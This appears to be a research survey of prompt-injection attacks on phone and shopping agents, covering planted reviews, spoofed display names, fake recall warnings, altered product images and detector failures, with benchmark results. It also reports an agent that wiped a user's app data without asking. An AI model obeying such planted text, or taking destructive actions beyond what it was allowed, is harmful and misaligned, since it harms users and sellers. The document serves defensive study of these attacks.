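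The agent's own taps are unlikely to set off a motion trigger, because software taps don't move the phone. The user might set it off by walking around while the agent works. Of the current phone agents, ByteDance's Doubao assistant seems the most likely to encounter these ads, since it operates Chinese apps. It is unclear whether a motion trigger would also work on a background display like the one Gemini uses.

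Most attacks would still require the agent to follow instructions after it arrives on the page. The agent might instead recognize that it is in the wrong place and go back. In the *ANGLER* tests on websites, most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's clicks on hostile ads led to no lasting harm. An attacker also can't count on the trigger, which the network controls, and would have to pay for many unwanted visits by people.

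Wu and colleagues did not test AI agents, and there appears to be no published test of how agents handle these ads. The nearest evidence comes from a study of interruptions in general, *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which agents carried out 236 tasks on an emulated phone with one disruption per run. When the disruption was a sudden jump to the home screen or the list of recent apps, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 74.2% to 63.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 72.9% to 61.4%. People's success rate on the same tasks fell only from 94.1% to 92.8%. Agents evidently have some trouble returning to their task, even when the screen they land on contains nothing hostile.

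### No known test through a real ad slot

No published study appears to have delivered a prompt injection to a phone agent through a real in-app ad slot. AdInject used a mock ad server and a desktop browser. The available phone experiments did not include both an ad and an injection.

Gan and colleagues' pop-up study included imitation full-screen ads, which a separate app drew over the screen, but the ads contained no planted instructions. Only 8 of the 92 pop-up templates were ads; the rest included permission requests, dialogs and notifications. Pop-ups as a group lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 74.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5.4's from 65.3% to 55.1%, while people's stayed at 94.1%. The study doesn't give separate results for ads, but it suggests that agents can learn to handle pop-ups. GUI-Owl-7B, a small model for operating phones, completed 43.2% of tasks with pop-ups before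 extra training, 45.3% after training without pop-ups and 54.2% after training with them.

Deivasigamani and colleagues planted instructions in nine places, including notifications, web pages, calendar entries and contacts, but not ads. In nearly all trials, the attacker's goal was to make the agent leave its task, look up the phone's build number and report it. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 82% of trials, depending on the framework and the model. Text in the tree can therefore redirect some agents, but several of these placements gave the attacker more freedom than an ad would. One was a hidden element in an app the researchers had built, and an advertiser could not add such an element to someone else's app.

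Jin and colleagues tested text in emails, messages and posts, as well as fake dialogs inside altered apps. The dialogs resemble a deceptive interstitial ad, but the attacker supplies the whole app. An ad buyer would have to achieve the same effect with an ad creative that a network accepts and an SDK displays.

Practical obstacles may partly explain the gap. Researchers usually test phone agents on emulators, and the splash-ad study shows that some ad networks don't serve ads to emulators. A live campaign would also probably break the network's rules, and it would show the attack to ordinary users unless researchers limited it to an app installed only on their own phones.

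## AgentHazard and MIRAGE, tests of posts, reviews and product descriptions in phone apps

An attacker who posts a review or a product description needs only an account, not an ad budget or an ad network's approval. Researchers have tested this route on phone agents much more than they have tested in-app ads. The two studies that concentrate on it, AgentHazard and MIRAGE, put false text where apps normally show text from strangers and measured how often agents acted on it. Both simulated the posts instead of publishing them.

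### How AgentHazard changes what an agent reads

AgentHazard is the test system used in the July 2025 paper *Hijacking JARVIS*, where it had 58 live tasks and a static set of screens from 14 commercial apps. That version compared three levels of lure, which misled agents in 9.8%, 24.8% and 28.8% of cases. *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version, updated in April 2026, with 122 live tasks in 12 apps and more than 3,000 static scenarios from 33 commercial apps. The numbers below come from this later version.

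As in the first version, the attacker can only publish ordinary content, such as a post, a product description or a file name. Testing such an attack with real posts would be hard to repeat, because apps choose what to show according to the time, the network and the user's history. AgentHazard therefore replaces text on the phone itself:

1. The researchers specify an app, a screen, an element on that screen (such as a title) and the false text.
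2. An Android app watches for that screen. When the screen appears, it draws the false text over the original in a matching style.
3. It makes the same change in the accessibility tree, so an agent gets the same words from either source.
4. The system records the agent's actions and checks whether any of them is the one the text was meant to cause.

In one example, the user asks the agent to add a song to a music library. The researchers change a singer's display name to read like the label of a button for adding songs. On a real service, musicians control their display names, which appear wherever their songs do.

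The false texts averaged about 10 tokens and never exceeded 30, so they would fit in a title or a username. But they referred to the user's task, which a real poster would often not know. For the static set, a language model wrote each text after receiving both the screenshot and the task. A seller can guess that an agent on a product page is there to shop, but someone posting in a general social feed would find it much harder to guess the agent's task.

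### Results on live tasks

Each live task contained one false text on one screen, meant to make the agent either tap a spot chosen by the attacker or abandon the task. The misleading rate is the share of runs in which the agent did so. A misled agent could still recover and complete the user's task, so the researchers measured completion separately.

Liu and colleagues report an average misleading rate of 42.0% across six agents, most of which they ran with several models. The average share of tasks completed fell from 30.8% to 17.2%. With GPT-4o, M3A, an agent that read both the screenshot and the tree, was misled in 50.5% of runs, and its completion rate fell from 47.4% to 18.9%. T3A, a text-only agent, was misled in 36.5% of runs with the same model.

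UI-TARS-1.5, the only commercial agent in the test, did far better. It was misled in 8.8% of runs, and its completion rate fell only from 55.3% to 52.4%. Its developers trained it specifically to operate interfaces, and the researchers suggest that such training teaches a model to choose elements more by type and position than by wording. An earlier UI-TARS model also resisted AdInject's ads better than the general models did, which fits this explanation.

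The 42.0% figure is less informative about posts and reviews than it first appears, because the researchers ran the live tasks in open-source apps to make them repeatable. These apps handle things like notes, recipes, expenses, contacts, music and text messages. A stranger can send a text message or share a file with a misleading name, but it is harder to see how they would rename a recipe in someone's private collection. The static set covers the more obvious targets, including Taobao, Temu, RedNote, X (still labeled Twitter) and YouTube.

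### Screenshots help agents and expose them

In the static set, a model saw one screen and chose one action, so the researchers could give the same model the interface text, a screenshot, or both. The table shows the misleading rates in percent.

| Model | Text only | Screenshot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.8 | 60.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.6 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.7 | – | – |
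| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 11.5 | 16.6 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.2 | 18.6 | 11.3 |

The overall average was 36.1%. All four models that could use images were misled more often with a screenshot than with text alone. For most of them, the screenshot also improved performance on clean screens. GPT-5 chose the right action 84.5% of the time from a screenshot and 72.8% from text. Removing screenshots to make an agent safer would therefore usually make it worse at its job.

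Liu and colleagues suggest that false text benefits from the visual prominence designers give to important elements. A model given both the screenshot and the text also receives the false text twice, which may add to the effect. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. Adding the screenshot to the text left its misleading rate unchanged, but the attack then reduced the model's success rate by 19.4 percentage points instead of 9.3.

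GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were much harder to mislead than GPT-4o, but each still took the attacker's action about one time in six when given only a screenshot. Gemini also operates Android apps from screenshots alone.

The models also had different weaknesses. False text led GPT-4o to abandon the task in 67.8% of cases and to tap the wrong place in 37.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to tap the wrong place (22.8%) than to abandon the task (6.0%). An attacker who doesn't know which model will read a post therefore can't be sure which kind of false text will work best.

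An attacker could use several posts to cover more than one possibility. On 18 of the live tasks, one false text misled M3A with GPT-4o in 50.0% of runs. Repeating the same text three or five times gave 47.2%, a difference of about one run in 36. But when three elements combined both kinds of lure, the rate rose to 83.3%. Some of that increase is expected because the agent had two ways to fail. The result still suggests that a test with one planted text may understate what several cooperating accounts could do.

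### An agent that wiped an app's data

In one run, the agent did much more damage than the attack required. The user had asked Aria UI, an agent running on GPT-4o, to delete certain recipes from the Broccoli recipe app, but the app displayed a false notice that the task could not be done. The agent treated the app as broken and tried to repair it. Without asking the user for permission, it opened the phone's settings and cleared the app's storage, which deleted every recipe the user had saved.

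The false notice didn't mention settings or deletion. The agent worked out this repair by itself, from a false belief about the app. AdInject exploited the same weakness when it presented an ad as an obstacle, but the consequences here were harder to predict. A filter that looked only for dangerous commands would have missed the notice.

Liu and colleagues chose this case because it was extreme, and they note that most attacks caused only a wrong tap or an early stop. The attacker had no obvious benefit from it, but losing data to a confused agent is just as bad for the user whether or not anyone profits. The researchers recommend that agents ask the user before any destructive action, even when an app seems to be malfunctioning. Asking first would have stopped this run even if the agent had believed the lie.

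### Training a model to resist

The researchers also tried to remove the weakness through training. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on ordinary phone tasks, and another on screens with false text, each paired with the correct action.

| Training | Right action on clean screens | Right action with false text | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 6.1% | 61.5% |
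| Ordinary tasks | 44.6% | 7.5% | 74.6% |
| Screens with false text | 43.0% | 24.5% | 30.6% |

Ordinary training made the model much better at its job but also easier to mislead. Practice with interfaces evidently doesn't guarantee resistance, so it may not be enough to explain UI-TARS-1.5's good result. That result must depend on how its developers trained it or on something else about the agent.

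Training on false text more than halved the misleading rate compared with ordinary training and had almost no effect on performance on clean screens. The remaining rate of 30.6% is still high, but the test consisted mainly of screens that larger models had gotten wrong. The experiment used one small model and a single pass through the training data, so it gives little idea of what a major developer could achieve.

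### How MIRAGE makes its samples

In AgentHazard, a person has to mark where a stranger could write. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates that step and most of the others, turning an ordinary screenshot into a set of attack samples in three stages.

The first stage, the Localizer, finds the parts of the screen that hold user-generated content, such as reviews, comments, usernames and photos. A vision-language model proposes these regions, text-recognition software tightens their borders, and a second check removes mistakes. The final set has 589 regions from 96 screenshots, or about six per screenshot.

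The Generator then writes a harmless user request and a text that suits both the spot and the attacker's aim. A model rejects drafts that read like obvious commands, and an image editor draws the accepted text into the screenshot in the app's style. Finally, the Curator discards badly drawn samples and balances the rest so that no single aim dominates.

The result was 1,111 samples from ten apps, covering eleven aims. In one example, the user wants the agent to find reviews that mention battery life, and a planted review leads it to add the product to the cart instead. Each sample tests a single decision, and the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the one the attacker wanted.

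The researchers tested five general models in a simple agent wrapper. GPT-4o-mini chose the attacker's action in 30.2% of samples, Qwen3-VL-8B in 28.9%, GLM-4.5V in 28.6%, Qwen3-VL-30B in 25.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 23.0%. The test did not include models trained specifically to operate phones, such as UI-TARS, or any of the leading commercial models of 2026.

Attacks appear to succeed more often when the text fits its surroundings. When the researchers replaced the Generator's texts with a fixed template for each aim, the success rate fell from 33% to 21% for GPT-4o-mini and from 24% to 10% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The two sets used different samples, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the direction agrees with AdInject, in which a plain order to click achieved nothing.

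### Which apps carry the most risk

Success varied more between apps than between models. The table gives the average over the five models.

| App | Samples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 59 | 43% |
| X | 117 | 35% |
| Facebook | 131 | 30% |
| Temu | 136 | 30% |
| Instagram | 129 | 25% |
| Shop | 85 | 25% |
| Telegram | 99 | 25% |
| Spotify | 123 | 24% |
| WhatsApp | 97 | 21% |
| TikTok | 135 | 20% |

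Guo and colleagues attribute the differences to how much of the screen each app gives to text written by users. Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu show this text in large blocks, while chat bubbles and short video captions leave an attacker less room. The explanation is plausible and, if true, would help app designers decide where to look first. But it remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not report how much of the screen the text occupies in each app.

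Amazon's first place is also uncertain, even though its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above TikTok's for every model. The 59 Amazon samples are variants of at most ten screenshots, so they are less independent than the intervals require. They also cover only seven of the eleven aims, because the system rejected more of the texts it wrote for Amazon's product pages. Success rates vary widely between aims, so the missing four could have raised or lowered Amazon's average considerably.

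Temu, another shopping app, has more than twice as many samples and a rate of 30%. The safest conclusion is that planted text in shopping apps worked on these models at least as often as it did elsewhere. Amazon's 43% may reflect the sample as much as the app.

### The attacker's aim matters more than the model

Attack success varied most with what the text was meant to make the agent do. Averaged over the five models, texts meant to make the agent wait succeeded 72% of the time and texts meant to make it go back a page succeeded 8% of the time, a difference of 64 percentage points. The difference between the most and least vulnerable apps was 23 points, and between the most and least vulnerable models it was 7.

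Between these extremes, the agent gave the attacker's answer in 42% of samples, followed an external link in 40% and ended the task early in 26%. Attempts to make it enable a permission succeeded in 20%, and attempts to make it follow another user or tap the wrong item succeeded in 17% each. Guo and colleagues attribute these differences to what users normally write. A notice to wait or a pointer to more information looks like ordinary guidance, but a comment seldom gives a reason to press "back".

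The ranking does not reflect how much harm each attack does. Making an agent wait wastes the user's time but gains the attacker little. The 40% for external links is more worrying, because a post can lead the agent to the attacker's page just as an ad can.

Part of this success may come from the test's design. The researchers made each invented request slightly ambiguous, so that at least three parts of the screen were reasonable to tap, including every spot where they might plant text. They did this to give the planted text a fair chance of competing for the agent's attention, but it also means that an agent might have tapped the attacker's spot without any attack. The study did not run the same requests on clean screens to measure how often that would have happened.

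This affects some aims more than others. An agent has little reason to wait on a page that has already loaded, so the attack probably caused most of the 72%. The 17% for tapping the wrong item could include many misreadings that the attack didn't cause.

### Can software recognize the planted text?

Both studies tested whether a vision-language model could detect tampering in screenshots. The table gives the share of screens each detector flagged.

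| Detector | Pop-ups | Planted text | Clean screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, in AgentHazard | 98.3% | 37.9% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, in MIRAGE | – | 58.7% | 36.5% |

AgentHazard's detector caught almost every floating pop-up but missed most of the text that had replaced a title or a name. MIRAGE's detector caught more of the planted text, but only because it flagged far more screens overall, including clean ones. A screen with planted content was 3.7 times as likely as a clean one to trigger AgentHazard's detector, and 1.6 times as likely to trigger MIRAGE's. Neither detector is accurate enough to block screens automatically, and on a platform with millions of posts most alarms would be false.

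The averages don't show that the second detector was useless in some cases. On Spotify, it flagged 74% of attacked screens and 70% of clean ones. On Amazon, it flagged 44% of attacked screens and no clean ones, so an alarm there was evidence of an attack. Raising the detector's confidence threshold to 95% didn't solve the problem, since it still flagged 33.3% of clean screens and caught only 47.2% of attacks.

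It was best at detecting texts meant to end the task, catching 78% of them. It caught far fewer of those meant to make the agent open a link (46%), follow a user (41%) or type something (30%), so the texts most likely to benefit an attacker were among the hardest to detect.

Detectors of this kind might do even worse on planted text in practice than the table suggests. Guo and colleagues told theirs to look for signs such as mismatched fonts, colors and alignment. The samples could contain such flaws because an image editor had drawn the text. But when a stranger posts a real review, the app draws it exactly as it draws every other review, so the image has no such flaws. A detector would need to check what the text means and who wrote it.

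MIRAGE also tested whether more realistic samples succeeded more often. In a set of 200, the correlation between realism and success was −0.03, practically zero. MIRAGE concludes that filtering by visual quality would remove attacks at random instead of the dangerous ones. This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than the near-zero correlation suggests. A language model scored realism and gave most samples high marks, with an average of 4.28 out of 5, which left little variation to correlate with success. Its scores also agreed only loosely with human ratings.

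A text evidently doesn't have to look convincing to a person to work on an agent. Guo and colleagues tested AgentHazard's texts on their own five models in the three apps that both sets covered, Spotify, Temu and X. AgentHazard's texts succeeded 5 to 21 percentage points more often than MIRAGE's, although human raters found them less realistic, at 2.52 out of 5 against 3.02. The comparison isn't quite fair to either set, because AgentHazard's texts had only two aims and were drawn into the screenshots with simpler software.

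### How newer agents do

The models in MIRAGE are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the best ones in AgentHazard date from 2025. *MobileWorldSafety*, published in August 2026, tested somewhat newer agents and followed each run to its end. Chen and colleagues wrote 142 tasks for 13 Android apps and checked what had changed on the phone after each run, such as whether an email had gone to the attacker's address.

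All percentages in the table are shares of the runs in which the agent reached the planted text. In the runs not counted in any of the three percentage columns, the agent neither obeyed it nor finished the user's task.

| Agent's model | Runs that reached the text | Attack carried out | Attack begun but not confirmed | Attack resisted, task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 58.5% | 8.5% | 30.0% |
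| Qwen3.5-397B | 124 | 47.6% | 4.0% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 39.0% | 10.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 33.3% | 14.2% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 106 | 36.8% | 7.5% | 50.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 32.6% | 7.9% | 47.2% |

These results are considerably worse than AgentHazard's. Claude Sonnet 4 took the attacker's action on 11% to 19% of AgentHazard's static screens, while its successor wholly or partly followed the attacker's instructions in 47.5% of these runs. One likely reason is that AgentHazard's lures were only about as long as a title, while an email or web page has room for an instruction with a believable explanation. An agent that works through a whole task also has more opportunities to go wrong than one that chooses a single action.

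Only 30 of the 142 tasks involve the social network Mastodon and 15 a shopping app called Taodian, while 57 involve email and 33 text messages. Some tasks use several apps. Chen and colleagues found that messages addressed to the user worked well on all the general models, probably because they look like something the user is expected to deal with. Instructions in the output of external tools worked least well. The researchers plot the rates for community posts in a chart but do not give the numbers.

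More capable agents were not safer. Gemini 3 Pro, which reached the planted text most often, also followed it most often. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash followed it in 57.9% of runs when it reasoned before acting and in 51.2% when it didn't. With reasoning, it more often took a first step toward the attacker's goal when it would otherwise have given up. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may try to reconcile the suspicious instruction with the user's task instead of rejecting it.

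Qwen3.5 completed 89 of the 142 tasks without an attack and 58 with planted text. Most of the runs that the attacker derailed were ones the agent would have failed anyway. An agent that is struggling with a task seems more likely to follow a clear instruction, and the planted text often supplies one. If so, better agents might resist attacks somewhat better, simply because they get stuck less often, although Gemini 3 Pro's result is a reason not to rely on this.

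Warning the agent to distrust what it reads helped, but less than the drop in attack success rate suggests. For Qwen3.5, a warning in the standing instructions cut that rate from 51.6% to 37.0%. The number of runs in which the agent resisted the attack and completed the task hardly changed, from 58 to 60, while the number in which it neither obeyed the attack nor completed the task rose from 2 to 20. In most of the runs where the warning stopped the attack, then, the agent also failed to finish the task. That is better for the user than a successful attack, but not as good as an agent that ignores the text and carries on.

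Adding a scanner for injected text and a check before risky actions lowered the rate only a little further, to 35.7%. The scanner was good at spotting blunt attempts to override the agent's instructions but had trouble with text that looked like the normal state of the app. The detectors in AgentHazard and MIRAGE failed on the same kind of text.

None of these studies included models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, which resisted hostile ads on websites almost completely. Phone agents built on such models may obey injected instructions less than half the time, but their resistance to ads may not extend to reviews, which an agent often has to read and take seriously.

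### Planted text that an agent never reaches

A test that plants text on a fixed screen can make an agent look safer than it is, because the attack counts as failed even if the agent took another route and never saw the text. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this problem. Its system first records how an agent carries out a task. It then selects a screen on that route where the agent is about to make an important decision, places text there, and revises the text until the attack succeeds or the limit on attempts is reached.

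The benchmark has 83 cases in 12 apps, 44 with planted text and 39 with fake dialogs. Against three kinds of agent, the adaptive attacks succeeded more often than both prewritten human texts and earlier automated methods. Fixed tests such as AgentHazard can therefore underestimate how vulnerable an agent is to a determined attacker.

*Mobile Probe* is best understood as a measure of the worst case, because its attacker is much better informed than most people who post reviews. An ordinary poster cannot watch the victim's agent at work, then choose a screen and keep trying until something succeeds. A well-funded attacker could come closer by buying the same phone and practicing on it, since many users give the same agent similar tasks.

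### App-store reviews

There appears to be no published test of injected text in app-store reviews. AgentHazard, MIRAGE and *MobileWorldSafety* list the apps they use, and none of those apps is an app store. This gap matters because an agent that chooses the wrong app could install harmful software on the phone.

The shopping results are the closest substitute for tests on app store pages. Like a product page, an app's store page has a seller's description, reviews from strangers and one prominent button. On product pages in Amazon and Temu, the five models in MIRAGE took the attacker's action in 43% and 30% of samples, respectively. The same models would probably not be much better at resisting attacks in app reviews.

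Those rates do not predict how often a planted review would get an app installed, because none of MIRAGE's eleven aims was to install an app. The closest aim, tapping something other than what the user had asked for, succeeded in only 17% of samples. But an agent that stops before checkout might still install a free app, since no payment is involved. Reviewers' interests also differ from those of sellers, who want their own product chosen.

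The largest unknown is whether the agent would see the review at all. AgentHazard and MIRAGE both put the planted text on the screen. On a live service, a new review from an unknown account is one of thousands, and the app shows only a few first. The web agents that Nitu and colleagues tested rarely scrolled far, so they would rarely see a review below the first screen or two. A product title, a seller's name or a musician's display name largely avoids this problem, because the app shows it with every listing. No study has yet published a harmless test post on a live app and measured how often it reaches an agent's screen.

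## StakeBench, marketplace sellers against shopping agents

Sellers have a strong reason to mislead shopping agents that compare their products. StakeBench, a benchmark published in June 2026, tests attacks on such agents in a simulated web shop and sorts the attacks by whether they harm the user, a seller, or the platform that runs the shop.

### Why sellers are better placed than advertisers

A seller's listing is already live, and the shop's own search shows it to agents looking for that kind of product, so the seller can guess most of the user's request. The seller can also change the description and see whether sales rise. The attacker in AdInject had to write one ad for agents with every kind of task and had no chance to test anything.

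A seller also profits sooner, as soon as the diverted sale goes through, while an attacker who gets a click on an ad usually still needs the agent to do something on the landing page. Agents are less likely to choose a product tagged "Sponsored", and ordinary listings don't carry that tag. But a seller could lose their account and sales history if the platform notices the attack.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) estimated how much of a price increase a single sentence in a listing can offset. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sales claim to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, describing headphones as a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers offset a 12.9% higher price, or about $17 on a $130 product. Claiming the top sales rank and over 100,000 customers offset 21.4%. For Claude Sonnet,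 the same claims offset only 1.8% and 8.0%, so a seller's gain depends on which model the shopping agent uses, which the seller can't see.

Competition can push sellers toward exaggeration even if nobody sets out to deceive. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the descriptions of real data-collection tools, with the sole goal of getting their own tool selected more often. The descriptions came to promise data that the tools mostly failed to return. In seven of ten markets, the most capable tool's share of buyers' choices ended at least ten percentage points lower than under the original descriptions. A better product can therefore lose sales without any prompt injection. The effect might be weaker in a shop with prices and ratings, because these markets sold software tools and showed buyers only the descriptions.

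Sellers can also attack each other. Buecheler and colleagues describe earlier research in which web pages made AI search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors'. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended everyone's products less. Each seller may have a reason to attack even though all would be better off if none did.

### How StakeBench works

A seller normally controls a product's title, description, images and other details, while customers write the reviews, though a seller can use another account to review a rival's product. StakeBench planted the text for all its main indirect attacks in reviews. Its results therefore provide little evidence about titles and descriptions, even though an agent is more likely to see those.

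The benchmark has 22 attack templates, 13 indirect and 9 direct. The direct templates serve only as a comparison, because they require the attacker to write into the agent's instructions, which a seller cannot do. Applying each template to 12 product categories gave 264 cases. The researchers ran each case three times with every combination of two agents and two models, for 3,168 trials in total.

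Of the two agents, NanoBrowser is a browser extension with separate modules for planning and navigation, while BrowserUse runs everything in one loop. GPT-5 judged whether each attack had achieved its goal through an action, such as a completed order, and whether the user's task had gone wrong. Its verdicts on attack success matched those of human reviewers in 90.7% of the runs they checked.

| Agent | Model | Indirect attack succeeded | User's task disrupted by indirect attack | Direct attack succeeded |
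|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% | 79.01% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% | 85.80% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% | 92.28% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% | 76.85% |

Rijo gives 68.16% as the highest rate for indirect attacks, apparently from an earlier version of the results, but the difference is trivial. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the indirect success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by less than one in BrowserUse, so a model's result in one agent is a poor guide to its safety in another.

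### Who bears the harm

The next table averages the indirect attacks over the four combinations of agent and model.

| What the attack tries to achieve | Party harmed, as StakeBench classifies it | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent publishes order or payment data | User | 17% | 38% |
| Agent publishes personal information | User | 18% | 44% |
| Agent buys the attacker's preferred product | User | 77% | 10% |
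| Agent changes the delivery address or another order detail | User | 56% | 4% |
| Agent gives a biased assessment of a product | Seller | 92% | 6% |
| Agent posts a damaging review | Seller | 41% | 85% |
| Agent cancels the purchase | Seller | 79% | 19% |
| Agent places duplicate orders | Seller | 29% | 46% |
| Agent goes around in a loop between products | Platform | 56% | 72% |

StakeBench also counts three broader harms to the platform: agents obey false claims of authority, take unauthorized actions, and skip normal procedures. These are additional labels for the same runs, not separate attacks. For example, a fake shop notice can harm a buyer and make the shop's real notices less trustworthy.

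"Disrupted" has a narrow meaning here, and the column is better read as a measure of how often the agent visibly failed to do its job. With NanoBrowser and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one attack on the order details succeeded in 83% of runs, yet the judge counted none of them as disrupted, even though such an attack could send the user's parcel to a stranger.

### A sale that disappears quietly

The attack most useful to a dishonest seller leaves the buyer with an acceptable product. In one template, the user asks the agent to read a product's reviews and allows it to buy something else if the reviews recommend it. A planted review steers the agent to a particular alternative, which the agent orders before reporting that it has finished.

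The user may be content, and the agent would pass a check that it completed its task. The seller of the original product has lost a sale and sees only a visit that did not end in a purchase. StakeBench lists this attack under harm to users because the agent abandoned the product they had asked for, but the seller who lost the sale may lose more than the user. With BrowserUse and GPT-5, the attack succeeded in all 36 runs and never disrupted the task.

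That perfect score partly reflects the freedom the user had given the agent. An agent that follows a review after being told to consider reviews has been too trusting, but it hasn't exceeded its instructions. In a similar task, removing the permission to complete purchases with the account's stored details lowered the attack success rate from 77.8% to 66.0%. Removing the user's explanation that time was short lowered it to 61.1%.

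The attack works best for direct competitors. When the attacker's product was in the same category as the one the user wanted, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser. When the product was in a different category, the rates were 31% and 28%.

A rival can also stop a sale without offering an alternative. Reviews containing false safety recalls or billing warnings led agents to cancel the purchase in 79% of runs. In one version, GPT-5 canceled 56% of the time when the warning came with a matching low rating and 19% of the time with a high one. Gemini 2.5 Flash canceled 86% of the time in both cases. GPT-5's lower cancellation rate with high ratings offers little lasting protection, because whoever writes the review also chooses the rating.

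### An attack in a picture

In a separate test, the researchers added false best-seller badges and other promotional cues to one product image and left all the text on the page unchanged. BrowserUse with GPT-5 had to choose the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi. It chose the 15-pack in 3 of 30 runs (10%) with the original images, and in 23 of 30 (76.67%) when that pack's image had the added cues.

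A low rating weakened the effect. When the page showed ratings and the 15-pack had a low one, the agent chose the altered product in 23.33% of runs. The researchers did not report how often it chose the original image when ratings were present, so this figure doesn't show how much of the effect remained. The test also covered only one kind of product and one agent.

Even so, it exposes a gap in any filter that reads only titles, descriptions and reviews, because the text on the page was harmless. Text-recognition software would find the badge in the image, but "best-seller" is also a normal label in a shop. The filter would have to check the claim against sales figures, which the platform has but the agent usually doesn't.

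Some image edits contain no false statement to detect. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) used AI to make product photos more appealing by changing the background and setting, with instructions to leave the product unchanged. Shops have long done this for human customers, and it would be hard to call it an attack.

### Where persuasion ends and injection begins

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) defines persuasion as an open appeal to someone's conscious deliberation, and manipulation as covertly undermining their decision-making. In an easy case, a seller truthfully writes that 10,000 customers chose a product. This is persuasion, because the user can read the claim too and the agent can weigh it against the price. GPT-4o may give the claim too much weight, but that is poor judgment by the buyer's agent. Buecheler and colleagues also set the limit at truthfulness.

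In one example of injection, Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies using web links, many of them "Summarize with AI" buttons, to give users' AI assistants hidden instructions, such as to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. This is injection because the company gives orders in the user's name without the user's knowledge, even though these were real businesses and the makers of the tools they used sell the method as a marketing technique. It would still be injection if the company deserved the recommendation, so truthfulness can't be the only test of injection.

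The false badge on the Diet Pepsi is harder to classify. StakeBench treats it as an injection, but the badge contains no instruction and could deceive a person in the same way. If injection means that a model follows information as if it were an instruction, the badge is closer to false advertising.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that the division between instructions and data is the wrong test. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The request is ordinary, and the right response depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores every such statement will also ignore genuine approvals. By this reasoning, the badge and a fake system notice work the same way, since each makes a false claim that would justify the agent's action if it were true.

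A marketplace that scans listings only for commands might catch the companies' hidden instructions but would let the badge through. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which in one version claimed an authorization the user had not given. Two injection detectors from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares spotting a well-developed attack to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

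Models that are weak against prompt injection may also be weak against ordinary marketing tactics. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested sellers' use of both in one simulated market. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the attempts. Some other models often sent all their payments to the manipulative seller after an injection, and they also paid such sellers more when the sellers used only psychological tactics. A seller might therefore profit from those models without breaking any rule against injection.

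### What should carry over to phones

StakeBench tested web agents, but the diverted sale should carry over well to shopping apps because it depends on how the agent weighs reviews and doesn't require a browser. In MIRAGE, planted text in screenshots of the Amazon and Temu apps also misled models. A user who asked for a particular speaker might notice the switch when checking the cart before paying, but one who asked for any good speaker probably wouldn't.

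Working from screenshots is unlikely to protect a phone agent. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tested agents that were given screenshots, accessibility trees or the page's code, and found very small differences in attack success. The altered picture should also work on agents that use screenshots, if the badge is still legible on a small screen.

Gemini is meant to pause before payment and address changes, which should make duplicate orders and diverted parcels less likely. These pauses would not prevent a canceled purchase, because an agent can take the product out of the cart.

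A phone agent may also never read a planted review, because each screen shows less and the user may not have asked it to consult the reviews, as StakeBench's users often did. On the web, one group of attacks against BrowserUse succeeded in 97.2% of runs when the agent started at the planted instruction, compared with 70.8% when it started from the shop's homepage. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to agents that failed before they reached the review. More capable agents will reach it more often, so they could be easier to attack unless they also become better at judging what they read.

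## Injection text found on live websites

Laboratory tests measure how agents respond to text that researchers planted, not whether anyone else plants such text. Most of the evidence on that question comes from security companies, which sell products against the threat they describe. Their reports show that people publish injections, some of them for money. Nearly all the known examples are on websites whose operators control the whole page, not in ads, reviews or listings on someone else's service.

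### The Unit 42 survey

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. The company sells web filters and a security browser. The team searched telemetry from the company's security products for text addressed to AI systems. The paper gives the percentage of injections with each aim, but not how many pages the team checked, how many contained injections, or what period the search covered.

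The total was probably more than 250 pages, because 4.3% of the addresses ended in .dev and 4.0% in .org, and such a small difference is possible only if the total is fairly large. The survey can't show how common injections are without the number of pages checked.

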